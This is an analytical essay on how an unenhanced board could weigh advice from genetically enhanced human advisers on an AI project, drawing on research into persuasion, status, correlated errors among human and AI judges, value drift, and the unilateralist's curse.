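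Most participants already had some opinion about British policy, whereas a board might have no firm view on whether a theory will hold for superintelligence, so the board would probably be easier to persuade. However, its members would have more at stake than people answering a survey.

These experiments measured changes in opinion on questions without agreed answers, so they can't show whether persuasion made people less accurate. The board could test this. Its staff could choose technical questions whose answers they already knew, and toss a coin to decide whether an adviser had to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. If the members accepted 85% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, they would learn that being convinced by her was almost no evidence that she was right. An adviser might hold back in such a test, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

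### How status creates influence

Status could give the advisers influence before they had made any argument. The sociologist Joseph Berger and others developed status characteristics theory to explain why some members of a group have more say than others. People look for signs of who is likely to do well at the group's task, such as a specific technical skill or membership of a social category they associate with competence. The group then gives a person who shows these signs more chances to speak, thinks better of what she says, and defers to her more often. As a result she contributes the most, which makes the group's expectations seem correct.

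In the theory's standard experiment, two people who can't see each other judge which of two patterns contains more white. The patterns are so evenly divided that neither answer is clearly right. The experimenter tells each person that the other disagreed, whether or not that is true, and lets them change their answer. People change it more often when they believe their partner has higher status.

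Everyone would know that an enhanced adviser had a specific ability, and people might also come to associate being enhanced with competence in general. According to the theory, status carries over to new tasks unless people have some reason to think it irrelevant. The board might therefore defer to her about what the public would accept, even though its members could be better judges of that.

People can also gain status just by acting confidently. In a 2009 study by Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff of the University of California, Berkeley, students in small teams had 45 minutes to plan a business and then rated one another. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that students thought the people who spoke most often were the most intelligent, though the teams' leaders had no higher SAT scores than the other members. In a second exercise, teams solved maths problems,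 and observers picked the most outspoken members as the most competent even when those members got answers wrong, according to dvm360's *Speak up-or forever fall behind*. In Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson says the most dominant quarter of students offered answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally able.

Enhanced advisers would be more capable than the board, so their confidence wouldn't mislead the board about that. But it could mislead the board about which adviser was best, or how much any of them knew. If an adviser sounded as certain about superintelligence as about last month's trial, the board would probably find her equally trustworthy on both.

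Researchers distinguish dominance, gaining influence through force and intimidation, from prestige, gaining it by sharing expertise that others respect. Cheng (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, had strangers judge one another after a group task and found that both strategies gained people influence. According to *Dominance and prestige*, a review that discusses this research, people with prestige gained influence because they made useful contributions, while dominant people apparently gained it by talking more and more assertively.

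Prestige therefore seems the safer basis for advisers' influence, but knowing more doesn't always bring more prestige. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports a study of people who already knew one another. People who scored high on a quiz had no more prestige than the rest, but likeable people had a good deal more. After ten years, the board would know its advisers just as well and might find the likeable ones more convincing.

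### Proof by intimidation

Benson-Tilsen expects and welcomes a related effect of enhancement. In a section of his 2025 essay titled "Proof by Intimidation", he imagines a researcher who is helping to build powerful AI. Today she can dismiss warnings from other clever people because she is clever too and knows more about AI. If many people were obviously smarter, better informed and more competent than her, and almost all of them said the work was extremely dangerous, she would find it harder to keep up her morale. He thinks this would make it harder for AI researchers to work together on such projects.

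He expects enhanced people to reach this conclusion more or less independently. If they did, their agreement would be evidence, and the researcher would be right to take it seriously. But she might lose heart without changing her mind, and stop saying that her critics were wrong while still thinking so.

The same pressure would affect anyone who disagreed with the advisers, including the board's red team. Suppose twenty enhanced advisers agree that approach A is safe, and an unenhanced critic thinks she has found a contradiction in their argument. She knows they are almost certainly more capable than she is and that her objection is probably a misunderstanding. If she keeps quiet for that reason, the board never hears her objection. Yet checking it might take only an afternoon, so it could be worth raising even if it had only a 5% chance of being right.

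Benson-Tilsen wants this pressure to discourage people from doing something irreversible, but in the board's case it would discourage them from objecting to something irreversible. The board might therefore welcome the pressure when its advisers urged caution, and try to resist it when they wanted to go ahead.

### Could the advisers be too clever to have influence?

Some research suggests that very intelligent people lose influence over a group. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a mathematical theory of this in 1985. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the theory and tests part of it.

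In Simonton's simplest model, only problem-solving matters, so influence keeps rising with intelligence, though more and more slowly. A second model adds that people have to understand a leader before she can influence them, and assumes that they can follow someone up to about one standard deviation (15 or 16 IQ points) above themselves. A third adds criticism from people who are more intelligent than the leader. Her influence then depends on the share of the group that can follow her minus the share that is abler than she is:

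| Leader's distance above the group's average | Share who can follow her | Share abler than she is | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.003% | Almost none | Almost 0 |

The difference is greatest at about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points. The final version of the theory applies the same rule to groups with different averages, so for a board with an average IQ of 130, the most influential adviser would have an IQ of about 148. An adviser with an IQ of 205, the level Benson-Tilsen proposes, would be five standard deviations above the board's average, and only about one person in 32,000 in a group with that average could follow her.

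Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, mostly in multinational companies, and had complete data, including intelligence scores, for 171 of them. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how each manager led. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then declined, and by about 128 the downward slope was statistically significant. The theory had predicted a peak at 124, which was within the margin of error.

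This evidence is limited. Allowing for the curve explained only about three percentage points more of the variation in ratings. The highest test score in the sample corresponds to an IQ of roughly 146, so the study can't show what would happen at 205. The ratings also measured how leaders appeared to others, not how good their decisions were.

Antonakis and colleagues stress this last point themselves. They cite Simonton's work on American presidents, in which higher estimated intelligence went with better ratings from historians (a correlation of 0.55). Yet the brightest presidents tended to enter office with the narrowest margins of victory. Other research, on 48,558 people in the US and Britain, found hardly any sign that higher ability becomes a disadvantage in education, work or social life. If the decline is real, it may mainly be in how highly groups rate their leaders.

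### What a very large gap might do

Simonton's reasons for expecting a decline are more useful here than the exact curve. Very intelligent leaders may offer solutions that others can't understand, use overly complex language, and seem remote from the group. These problems could get worse as the intelligence gap between leader and group widened.

However, people often follow advice they can't understand. A patient can agree to an operation without understanding her surgeon's reasoning. If the board judged its advisers by their results, Simonton's simplest model might fit better than the others, in which case a very large gap would increase the advisers' influence. His other models also assume that leaders don't simplify what they say. Enhanced advisers could learn to simplify, although a simplified argument might leave out the step that was wrong.

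So the two bodies of research may not conflict. As the gap grows, board members can follow less of the argument and have to rely more on what else they know about the adviser. They might do whatever she says if they know of an impressive series of successes, or ignore her if they know mainly that she is strange and hard to talk to. The same board might do both, trusting its advisers after a successful trial and ignoring them after an embarrassing mistake. In all of these cases, the board's decision would depend little on whether the plan was sound.

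The board could use intermediaries who are closer to it in ability. But if people can follow someone only 15 points above themselves, as Simonton's theory roughly assumes, connecting an adviser at 205 to a board at 130 would take four intermediaries and five explanations. If each explanation has a 90% chance of preserving the argument, the argument has a 59% chance of reaching the board intact. The last intermediary would probably have the most influence over the board, though she might understand the original argument less well than the other intermediaries.

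### Limiting what advisers say and how they say it

Asking for advice in writing should make it less persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But the conversations also contained more material, so a thousand-page report might be persuasive too. Limiting the length of advice also seems wise, because the AI became much less persuasive when the researchers restricted its replies.

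These measures would weaken good advice along with bad. The psychologists' experiments on advice showed that people already give too little weight to advisers who are much better than they are. The stronger reason to put advice in writing is that it gives someone a fixed list of claims to check before the board votes.

Some direct evidence supports anonymity. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name. Hiding names removes this large effect of prestige, but it doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting mistakes. Hiding authors' names made no difference to how many planted weaknesses medical reviewers found.

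If the board knew that every proposal came from an enhanced adviser, hiding the names would protect it only from favouring some advisers over others. The project could mix in proposals from unenhanced researchers, though members might still tell them apart. Anonymity would also hide the advisers' track records, which are some of the best evidence the board has. The project could keep most of that evidence by giving each adviser a code number and showing the board how her past predictions turned out.

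### Keeping advisers out of the room

Juries hear expert witnesses in court and then deliberate without them. The board could do the same with its enhanced advisers. Anderson and Kilduff's results support this indirectly, because advisers who aren't in the room can't gain influence by talking the most or answering first. However, they didn't test removing dominant members, so their study doesn't show how much this would improve decisions.

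Once the advisers left, the board could no longer ask questions as they came up. Questioning can expose an error, as it did with Wiles's first proof, so the members should question the advisers thoroughly before then. The board could send any later questions to the advisers in writing and keep the replies on record.

Separate staff could then check what the advisers had said. The participants in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing false claims during a conversation, but a person with a few days and a library could find many of them. Checking would work for statements about past experiments, but it would help much less with conceptual claims, or with a misleading selection of true facts, unless the staff knew which facts were missing.

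The advisers' status could influence the staff as well. Those who worked alongside the advisers every day, or hoped to join their team later, might become reluctant to contradict them. The board should probably hire and promote its staff without consulting the advisers.

A delay between the advice and the vote might also help, because the AI's persuasive effect had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again. The board could vote privately after the hearing and again some months later. If support for a plan fell sharply without new evidence, some of the initial support had probably come from the conversation itself. But members might equally have forgotten good arguments, so the drop would be a reason to reread the case rather than reject it.

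### Genuine dissent

The board could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every proposal. In experiments around 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that genuine dissenters did more than devil's advocates to improve the thinking of the people around them. Devil's advocates could even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

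Nemeth's participants were roughly equal in ability, so her experiments don't show that one dissenter could hold out against twenty much more capable people. But they suggest that an assigned red team is a weak substitute for people who actually doubt approach A. The board could reserve some places on the red team for researchers who had argued against A before they were appointed, and protect their jobs if A later turned out to be right.

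It would also have to keep such people from falling silent. Each red team member could write down her objections and her estimate of the chance that A would fail, both before and after learning what the advisers had concluded. If her estimate stayed at 30% but her objections were missing from the second version, the board should ask her why.

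## Do several advisers protect against values that drift together?

A board that worries about one adviser's values could appoint twenty advisers and act only when most of them agree. It seems unlikely that most of them would drift in the same direction by chance, but they might if something they had in common caused the drift.

### Why numbers help, and when they stop helping

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for consulting more people, now called the jury theorem. It assumes that each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. Under those conditions, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. If advisers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, a vote of nine 90%, and a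 vote of twenty-one 97%. When each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group makes the vote less accurate. If advisers are each right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of twenty-one is right 17% of the time.

Suppose each of twenty advisers has a 20% chance of drifting toward values that would lead her to support a bad plan. If they drift independently, most of them will drift in only about one case in 1,800. If a single cause affects all of them or none, they will all drift in one case in five, and appointing more advisers won't change that.

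Most real groups fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how much people's errors have in common by a correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A group of n advisers is then worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each adviser's estimate has an error with variance s², the average of n estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m, and setting the two equal gives the formula for m. One can also split each error into a private part and a shared part, with r as the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging more estimates shrinks the private part but not the shared part, so no number of advisers is worth more than 1/r independent ones.

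| Correlation r | 5 advisers | 20 advisers | 100 advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If each adviser's estimate of the chance of disaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of twenty independent estimates is off by about 2. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits on precision in general and called them "remarkably low".

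### Measurements from AI models

Nobody can measure r for enhanced advisers, since none exist. But researchers have measured it for AI models, which people often consult as a panel in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One reason may be that accurate models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. If the same is true of people, making every adviser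 more capable would make it less useful to have many of them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more such models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. Independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

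People did better on the same task. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, but the ten were separate annotators, not colleagues who had grown up and worked together.

A panel can be worth having even if its members' judgments are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 AI judges of product labels that were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed every single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. Dissent helps a panel only if someone can tell which dissenter is right. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question has four options, fifteen random guessers will include the right answer about 98.7% of the time.

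These studies also depend on knowing the correct answers. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. On ambiguous sentences, some of the models' shared "errors" might have been reasonable readings that most people missed.

### What could make a cohort drift together

Enhanced advisers would have several things in common that could change their values in the same direction:

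- They might all have had the same enhancement, with the same side effects. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that the form of enhancement could itself shape interests and values, for instance by strengthening some kinds of thinking more than others.
- The same people might have selected them. If the project uses one test of altruism to choose its advisers, any flaw that the test can't detect could be present in all twenty.
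- They might have had similar childhoods. Parents who choose enhancement might want to enlist their children in a cause. Children who know they are enhanced might see themselves differently because of it, and if other people persecuted them, they might become bitter or selfish.
- They would work for the same institution, which would reward the same opinions in all of them.
- They might be isolated. If few other people could follow their conversations, they would have little contact with anyone whose ordinary reactions might make them reconsider.
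- They would talk to each other, so one adviser's mistake could spread to the rest.

Benson-Tilsen describes how some of these causes could combine. The first large group of enhanced people might become a close community whose members make the same mistakes and express the same views, and so check each other less. Society might then trust them too much, and they might become overconfident. Like the rest of his list, this is a possible danger, not a forecast.

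*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* takes a more favourable view of cohorts. It suggests that having several enhanced people reduces the risk of one person drifting in a strange direction, perhaps through loneliness or self-reinforcing personal quirks. Both views could be right, since companions could keep an adviser from drifting alone but make it easier for the whole group to drift together.

Intelligence itself might also cause drift. In *human intelligence may be alignment limited*, the pseudonymous writer bhauth argues that the trade-off for human intelligence was longer childhoods and a greater departure from the goals evolution gave humans. The original post, *AI self-improvement is possible*, hypothesizes that this limits how far human minds can improve themselves, because beyond some point the added drift outweighs the added ability.

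As evidence, bhauth points out that humans stray much further from evolution's goals than other animals do. Instead of just having children, clever people build model trains or gravitational-wave detectors. People also knowingly do things that will change their values, such as going to college or becoming parents. bhauth suggests that simpler systems in the brain monitor the cleverer ones and can overrule them, as when hunger defeats a diet. But people can learn to trick these monitors, as smokers do when trying to quit. If this is right, an enhancement that strengthened reasoning but not the monitors would presumably increase drift in everyone who received it.

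The same post offers a rival hypothesis, that high intelligence is rare because it requires unusually few harmful mutations. If so, germline engineering might remove the mutations without causing drift. The post doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, and its notion of drift differs from the one that matters to the board. Someone who would rather build a detector than have a tenth child has departed from evolution's goals, but may fully endorse the choice. The post's examples go in many directions. If enhanced advisers' values scattered like this, the advisers would disagree with each other and the board would probably notice, so the board's real problem would be values that drift in the same direction.

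### Agreement with two explanations

In a hypothetical case, all twenty advisers conclude that the project's AI should protect the interests of future digital minds, even if people alive today lose a great deal as a result. Most board members find this repellent. The advisers may have understood something about ethics that the board hasn't, or their values may have drifted together. In both cases, the board sees twenty sincere and very capable people giving the same reasons.

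Suppose that before hearing from the advisers, the board thought there was a 10% chance that the conclusion was right and they would all come to see it, and a 5% chance that it was wrong and shared drift would lead them all to it. If the advisers then all agree, the odds are 2 to 1 that they are right. Twenty more advisers with the same background wouldn't change these odds, because they would agree in either case.

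Agreement does rule out separate mistakes. If each adviser independently had a 5% chance of making this mistake, all twenty would make it about once in 10²⁶ cases. Their agreement is therefore overwhelming evidence that their conclusion has a common cause, but that cause could be either the truth or a change in their values.

The board can't apply the effective-number formula to values, because calculating r requires knowing which answers were wrong. The board eventually learns this for predictions about small trials, but it has no independent check on values. It also can't assume that r is the same for facts and values, because advisers whose factual errors were almost independent could all have acquired the same strange goal.

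### What happens to the values of very able people

Studies that follow able children into adulthood give some evidence about how their values develop. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary and colleagues (2008) studied 7,070 British people born in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence at age 10 were more likely at 30 to be antiracist and socially liberal, to support working women, and to trust the democratic political system. Educational qualifications explained part of this link, but occupational class explained none.

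The paper's title calls these adults "enlightened". A traditionalist could conclude from the same data that clever children had lost their parents' values. The data fit both descriptions, and a reader's choice between them depends mostly on the reader's own values. The role of education also suggests that part of the similarity came from shared institutions, though education could have given people good reasons as well as fashionable opinions.

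The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed people of much higher ability. Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness?* (2022) describes participants in their 50s and early 60s who, as children, had test scores that only one in 10,000 children their age reached. For *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values* (1996), Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow gave 203 adolescents in the top 1% of ability a questionnaire at age 13 and again twenty years later. It measured how much they cared about six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious. The researchers reported some stability in these values.

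This questionnaire measures priorities relative to each other, so a higher score on one value means a lower score on another. Someone who came to care half as much about everything would get the same scores as before. An adviser who had lost most of her concern for other people, along with most of her other concerns, could therefore pass the test.

None of this research suggests that great ability makes people dangerous. But one person in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, just over half of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven. The people studied were also unenhanced, and most of their parents, friends and employers were less able than they were. The studies therefore can't show what would happen to people far outside the present range, or to a small group of them who spent most of their time together.

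### An adviser who leans the other way

Advisers who deliberately slant their advice create a different problem, even if they make no mistakes. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser to Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased adviser who knows the right answer. The advisers speak in turn and hear each other, and the decider knows the direction and size of each one's bias.

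If both advisers want a larger system than the board does, the board gains nothing by adding the more biased one. The less biased adviser can exaggerate a little, knowing that the other wants an even larger system and won't correct her. In the working paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The board's average loss is 0.0083 if it listens only to the less biased adviser, and at least 0.0247 if both advisers affect the decision.

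An adviser with the opposite bias can help a great deal. Suppose Lena wants a smaller system than the board does, and Hugo wants one larger by 0.1. Lena names a scale first. If Hugo then asks for at least 0.2 more, the board accepts his scale. Otherwise it accepts Lena's.

If the right scale is 0.5, Hugo would like 0.6. When Lena says 0.5, he could object and get 0.7, but that is no closer to 0.6, so he agrees with her. If Lena says 0.45 instead, Hugo can object and get 0.65, which suits him much better. Lena would then end up with a larger system than if she had told the truth, so she tells the truth.

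This works whenever the right scale is below 0.8. Above that, Hugo can't ask for 0.2 more because the maximum is 1, so the board learns only that the right scale is between 0.8 and 1. Its average loss is still only about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 if it had listened to Hugo alone. But if both advisers are extremists, biased in opposite directions by at least half the full range each, the board learns nothing.

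If all twenty advisers had drifted towards building faster, the board would therefore gain more from one enhanced researcher who leaned moderately towards caution than from twenty more who leaned the same way as the others. But it would have to know which way everyone leaned. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) study a model in which only the experts know their own biases, and the decider asks about them before choosing whom to consult. Even an honest adviser couldn't answer correctly if she had drifted without noticing.

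### Making drift less shared, or easier to notice

Using different enhancement methods could make agreement among the advisers much more informative. In the example about digital minds, suppose two methods had each produced half the advisers. If each method had an independent 5% chance of causing this drift, the chance that both caused it would be 0.25%. The odds that the advisers were right would then be 40 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

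The advisers' chances of drifting might not be independent, though. The AI judges in *SynthAVE* had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. With those correlations, dividing twenty advisers into four groups of five would only raise them from the equivalent of 1.8 independent advisers to 2.4. There might also be no second enhancement method to use, since Benson-Tilsen expects only germline engineering to achieve very large gains.

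The project could also stagger enhancement by watching a few enhanced people for some years before enhancing more. A common side effect would then appear in three advisers before it could appear in twenty. This seems practical for adults, but with germline engineering each round would take decades. The older advisers would probably teach the younger ones, who might pick up their values along with their knowledge.

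Another possibility is to keep groups of advisers apart until each has written down its conclusions, so that talk between groups can't explain their agreement. Complete separation would slow research, and the isolation might itself cause drift. It would probably be better to let the groups exchange technical results freely and separate them only when they make recommendations or moral judgments.

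A comparison group of unenhanced people with similar schooling and work could help identify the cause of a change in the advisers' values. For advisers enhanced as embryos, the group might include unenhanced brothers and sisters. If both groups' values changed in the same way, the institution would be a likely cause. If only the enhanced advisers' values changed, the enhancement would be a more likely cause, but it could have changed their values by giving them insight. With twenty people in each group, chance alone would often produce differences of up to about 0.6 standard deviations on a questionnaire, so the project could easily miss a small change.

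Adults could record their values before being enhanced. Each could describe what she cared about, decide some difficult test cases, and list the kinds of argument that she thought ought to change her mind, then give the record to someone else to keep. This would be an easy substitute for having her earlier self review her later views. But she might not have thought of the arguments that later persuaded her. Someone enhanced as an embryo could make such a record only in childhood, and most people's values change between 13 and 33 even without enhancement.

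These remedies could help the board detect drift caused by a particular method, school or group of friends. They would help much less if very high intelligence itself pushed people's values in one direction, because every adviser would have that intelligence, whatever their method or group, and nobody in the comparison group would. Separate groups of advisers would then independently arrive at the same mistaken values, just as they would if they had all discovered something true.

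## Would advisers keep to advising when they think the deciders are wrong?

Suppose the board refuses to let the project build its AI with approach A. One of the twenty advisers is certain that A is safe and that a competitor will soon build an unsafe AI. If her values have drifted, she may not have noticed and may believe that she wants what is best for everyone. She can accept the refusal or try to get around it, and she will find it easier to accept if she thinks the board has a right to overrule her.

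### What makes the board boss?

Jason Brennan, in *Return of the Philosopher King?*, defends epistocracy, a system that gives people political power according to their competence and their good faith in using it. It could give better-informed citizens extra votes, or let a body of knowledgeable people veto laws that a democratic body has passed. Under the board's arrangement, the people who know less can instead block the people who know more. Brennan claims that people ought to adopt epistocracy if it would govern better than democracy. He doesn't claim to have proved that it would, since nobody has tried its most promising forms.

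Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring such a right from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for its power. He argues that a justification for power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, which excludes, for example, crazy or vicious ones.

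In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate about giving economists more political power, Estlund argued that experts have no right to rule if some reasonable citizens could doubt them. A citizen could certainly doubt whether people enhanced far beyond the present range still want what she wants. On Estlund's view, the advisers would then have no right to rule, even if there was nothing wrong with their values.

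Estlund's opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund agrees that numbers and fairness aren't enough, since a coin toss is fair but nobody would want to settle elections that way. He thinks a procedure has authority partly because it tends to get things right, and his model is the jury trial. A jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent should still not unlock the cell, because a properly conducted trial binds him even when its verdict is wrong. An adviser who thinks the board has made a mistake would be in a similar position.

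The comparison has two weaknesses. First, if board members can only guess whether a theory will hold for superintelligence, their votes lack the reliability that gives a jury's verdict its authority. One could reply that the procedure includes the advisers' evidence and the red team's report, just as a trial includes expert witnesses. Second, Estlund says the duty to obey mistaken decisions has limits but doesn't try to locate them. His example of a mistake that people should accept is an unjust tax that leaves them able to live decently. An adviser who thought the board's decision might kill everyone could agree with him about the tax and still disobey the board.

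Brennan grants that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power, but he argues that ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable people shouldn't hold power over others. This counts against an incompetent board without giving its power to the advisers, who would have to meet the same standard. The advisers would probably be competent enough, but the board exists because nobody can be sure of their good faith. One of Brennan's proposals, the "enfranchisement lottery", might suit both sides. Citizens drawn at random would earn a vote only by taking part in exercises that make them more competent, such as discussions with other citizens. An adviser would find it harder to dismiss a board of jurors chosen this way as ignorant.

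The philosopher Anne Jeffrey suggests another compromise, in which expert institutions may issue directives as long as these leave citizens several workable options. The advisers could then rule out plans they considered unsafe and leave the board to choose among the rest. However, this would give the advisers back much of the control over the agenda that the board's rules were meant to take from them.

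### Would enhanced people count for more?

Advisers might also claim a higher moral status than the people overruling them. Allen Buchanan argues against this idea in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable is a person, and all persons have equal moral status however well they reason. On this view, enhanced advisers would have the same moral status as the people they advise.

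Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that the threshold might hold only for moderate differences. A language school puts students of varying ability in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, the equal moral status of everyone alive today might show only that differences within the present human range don't matter. Agar thinks higher statuses probably exist, and that it would be wrong to risk creating beings who had one.

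He argues that nobody can say what would confer a higher status because, if it were a kind of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could do it and would already have the status. He therefore recommends deferring on this question to sincere beings who lack human limits. Similarly, he accepts that 0.999... equals 1 because better mathematicians say so, though it still seems absurd to him.

To take this advice, the board would have to believe its advisers' claim that they matter more than its members do. The advisers would gain a great deal from being believed, whereas a mathematician gains nothing by persuading Agar about a decimal. Sincerity isn't a sufficient safeguard either, because an adviser whose values had drifted could still be sincere.

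Even if the advisers had a higher status, it wouldn't follow that they should decide, because status in Agar's sense concerns how others may treat a being. Thomas Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes a claim that matters more to the board, though he doesn't endorse it. Adults exclude children from politics, and people might think that greatly enhanced beings could exclude ordinary adults on the same grounds, by creating institutions too complex for them to take part in. Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement*, argues that people whose morals, rather than intelligence, had been enhanced would seem to have a claim to extra political influence. He regards this as a reason to be very suspicious of moral enhancement, partly because a bogus science of it could justify giving power to the wrong people.

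The advisers can also base their complaint on equality. Someone enhanced as an embryo didn't choose it, and a rule that bars her from the board for life because of her genes looks like discrimination. A rule that nobody may vote on their own team's proposal would be easier to defend, because it would apply to everyone. But it would let other enhanced people join the board, and they might share whatever drift had affected the advisers.

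### How long would there be unenhanced deciders?

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because he sees a strong moral case for sharing an effective method and thinks restricting it would justifiably cause a lot of conflict. Parents already use related technologies to reduce their children's risk of disease, which strengthens the case for equal access.

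If the method worked only on embryos, there would still be many unenhanced people for decades, even with open access. Suppose every newborn were enhanced from some year onward, and the adult population had equal numbers at each age from 18 to 80. Unenhanced people would still be a majority of adults for 49 years. That might be long enough for a project lasting a few decades, though enhanced voters would gain influence over who appointed the board well before they became a majority.

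If adults could enhance themselves, board members would be tempted to do so to understand their advisers. Each would have a good reason, but if most of them did it, the board would become another group of enhanced people. The project could require members who enhanced themselves to leave, but it might then lose those who most wanted to understand the subject.

The unenhanced might also stop caring about the job. Benson-Tilsen lists as a possible harm that people who haven't benefited from enhancement could lose faith in their ability to influence those who have. They might feel helpless, and their values could change or weaken as a result. A board that felt this way would probably give its advisers whatever they asked for.

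### What an adviser could do instead of accepting a refusal

An adviser who disagreed with the board could argue in public, and the board and its staff would hear her reasons and could answer them. This is the least troubling form of resistance, unless her reasons include details that would help someone else build a dangerous system.

Resigning is just as open, and she gives up more by doing it. One resignation would give the board a useful warning, but if all twenty threatened to leave, that would be closer to a veto, because nobody could replace them. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) reports a similar worry about generals from a scholar named Golby, who argued that encouraging officers to resign in protest would damage the trust that makes civilians willing to hear their advice. He thought it better to ask whether officers had spoken candidly before the decision.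 If advisers often threatened to resign, the board might start treating each recommendation as an ultimatum.

If an adviser leaked documents, the public would learn what the board had decided, but might not learn who the leaker was or what she had left out.

Working slowly would be much harder to detect, because research results are unpredictable. If an adviser who is trying has a 10% chance of an important result in any month, she will have none in a year about 28% of the time and none in two years about 8% of the time. A year without results would therefore be weak evidence that she had stopped trying.

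She could also keep working hard but report selectively. In the earlier example, raising one estimate of the chance of disaster from 2% to 2.9% reversed the board's choice, and the board couldn't check the number.

Finally, she could act alone. She might start the system herself, if she had access to it, or give the method to someone who would.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can be dangerous in this way even if everyone in it wants the best for the world. Suppose each member can carry out some plan without the others' agreement and will do so if she thinks it would do more good than harm. If the plan is harmful and each member has a probability p of misjudging it, then with N members whose errors are independent,

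probability that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of the twenty advisers has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Lowering that to 10% would require advisers who each have only about a 0.5% chance of making this mistake.

The unilateralist's curse is the opposite of Condorcet's jury theorem. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic member instead of the majority, so adding advisers makes a harmful action more likely even if it makes a vote more reliable. Correlated errors weaken a panel's advice, but they reduce this risk. If all twenty advisers always made the same mistakes, the chance of someone acting wrongly would be only 10%, the same as for a single adviser, though none of them would object when the others were wrong.

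The same arithmetic applies to blocking a good plan. If the project required all twenty advisers to agree before it submitted a plan, and each independently objected to 10% of good plans by mistake, it would lose 88% of them. The project should therefore be careful about giving any single adviser a veto.

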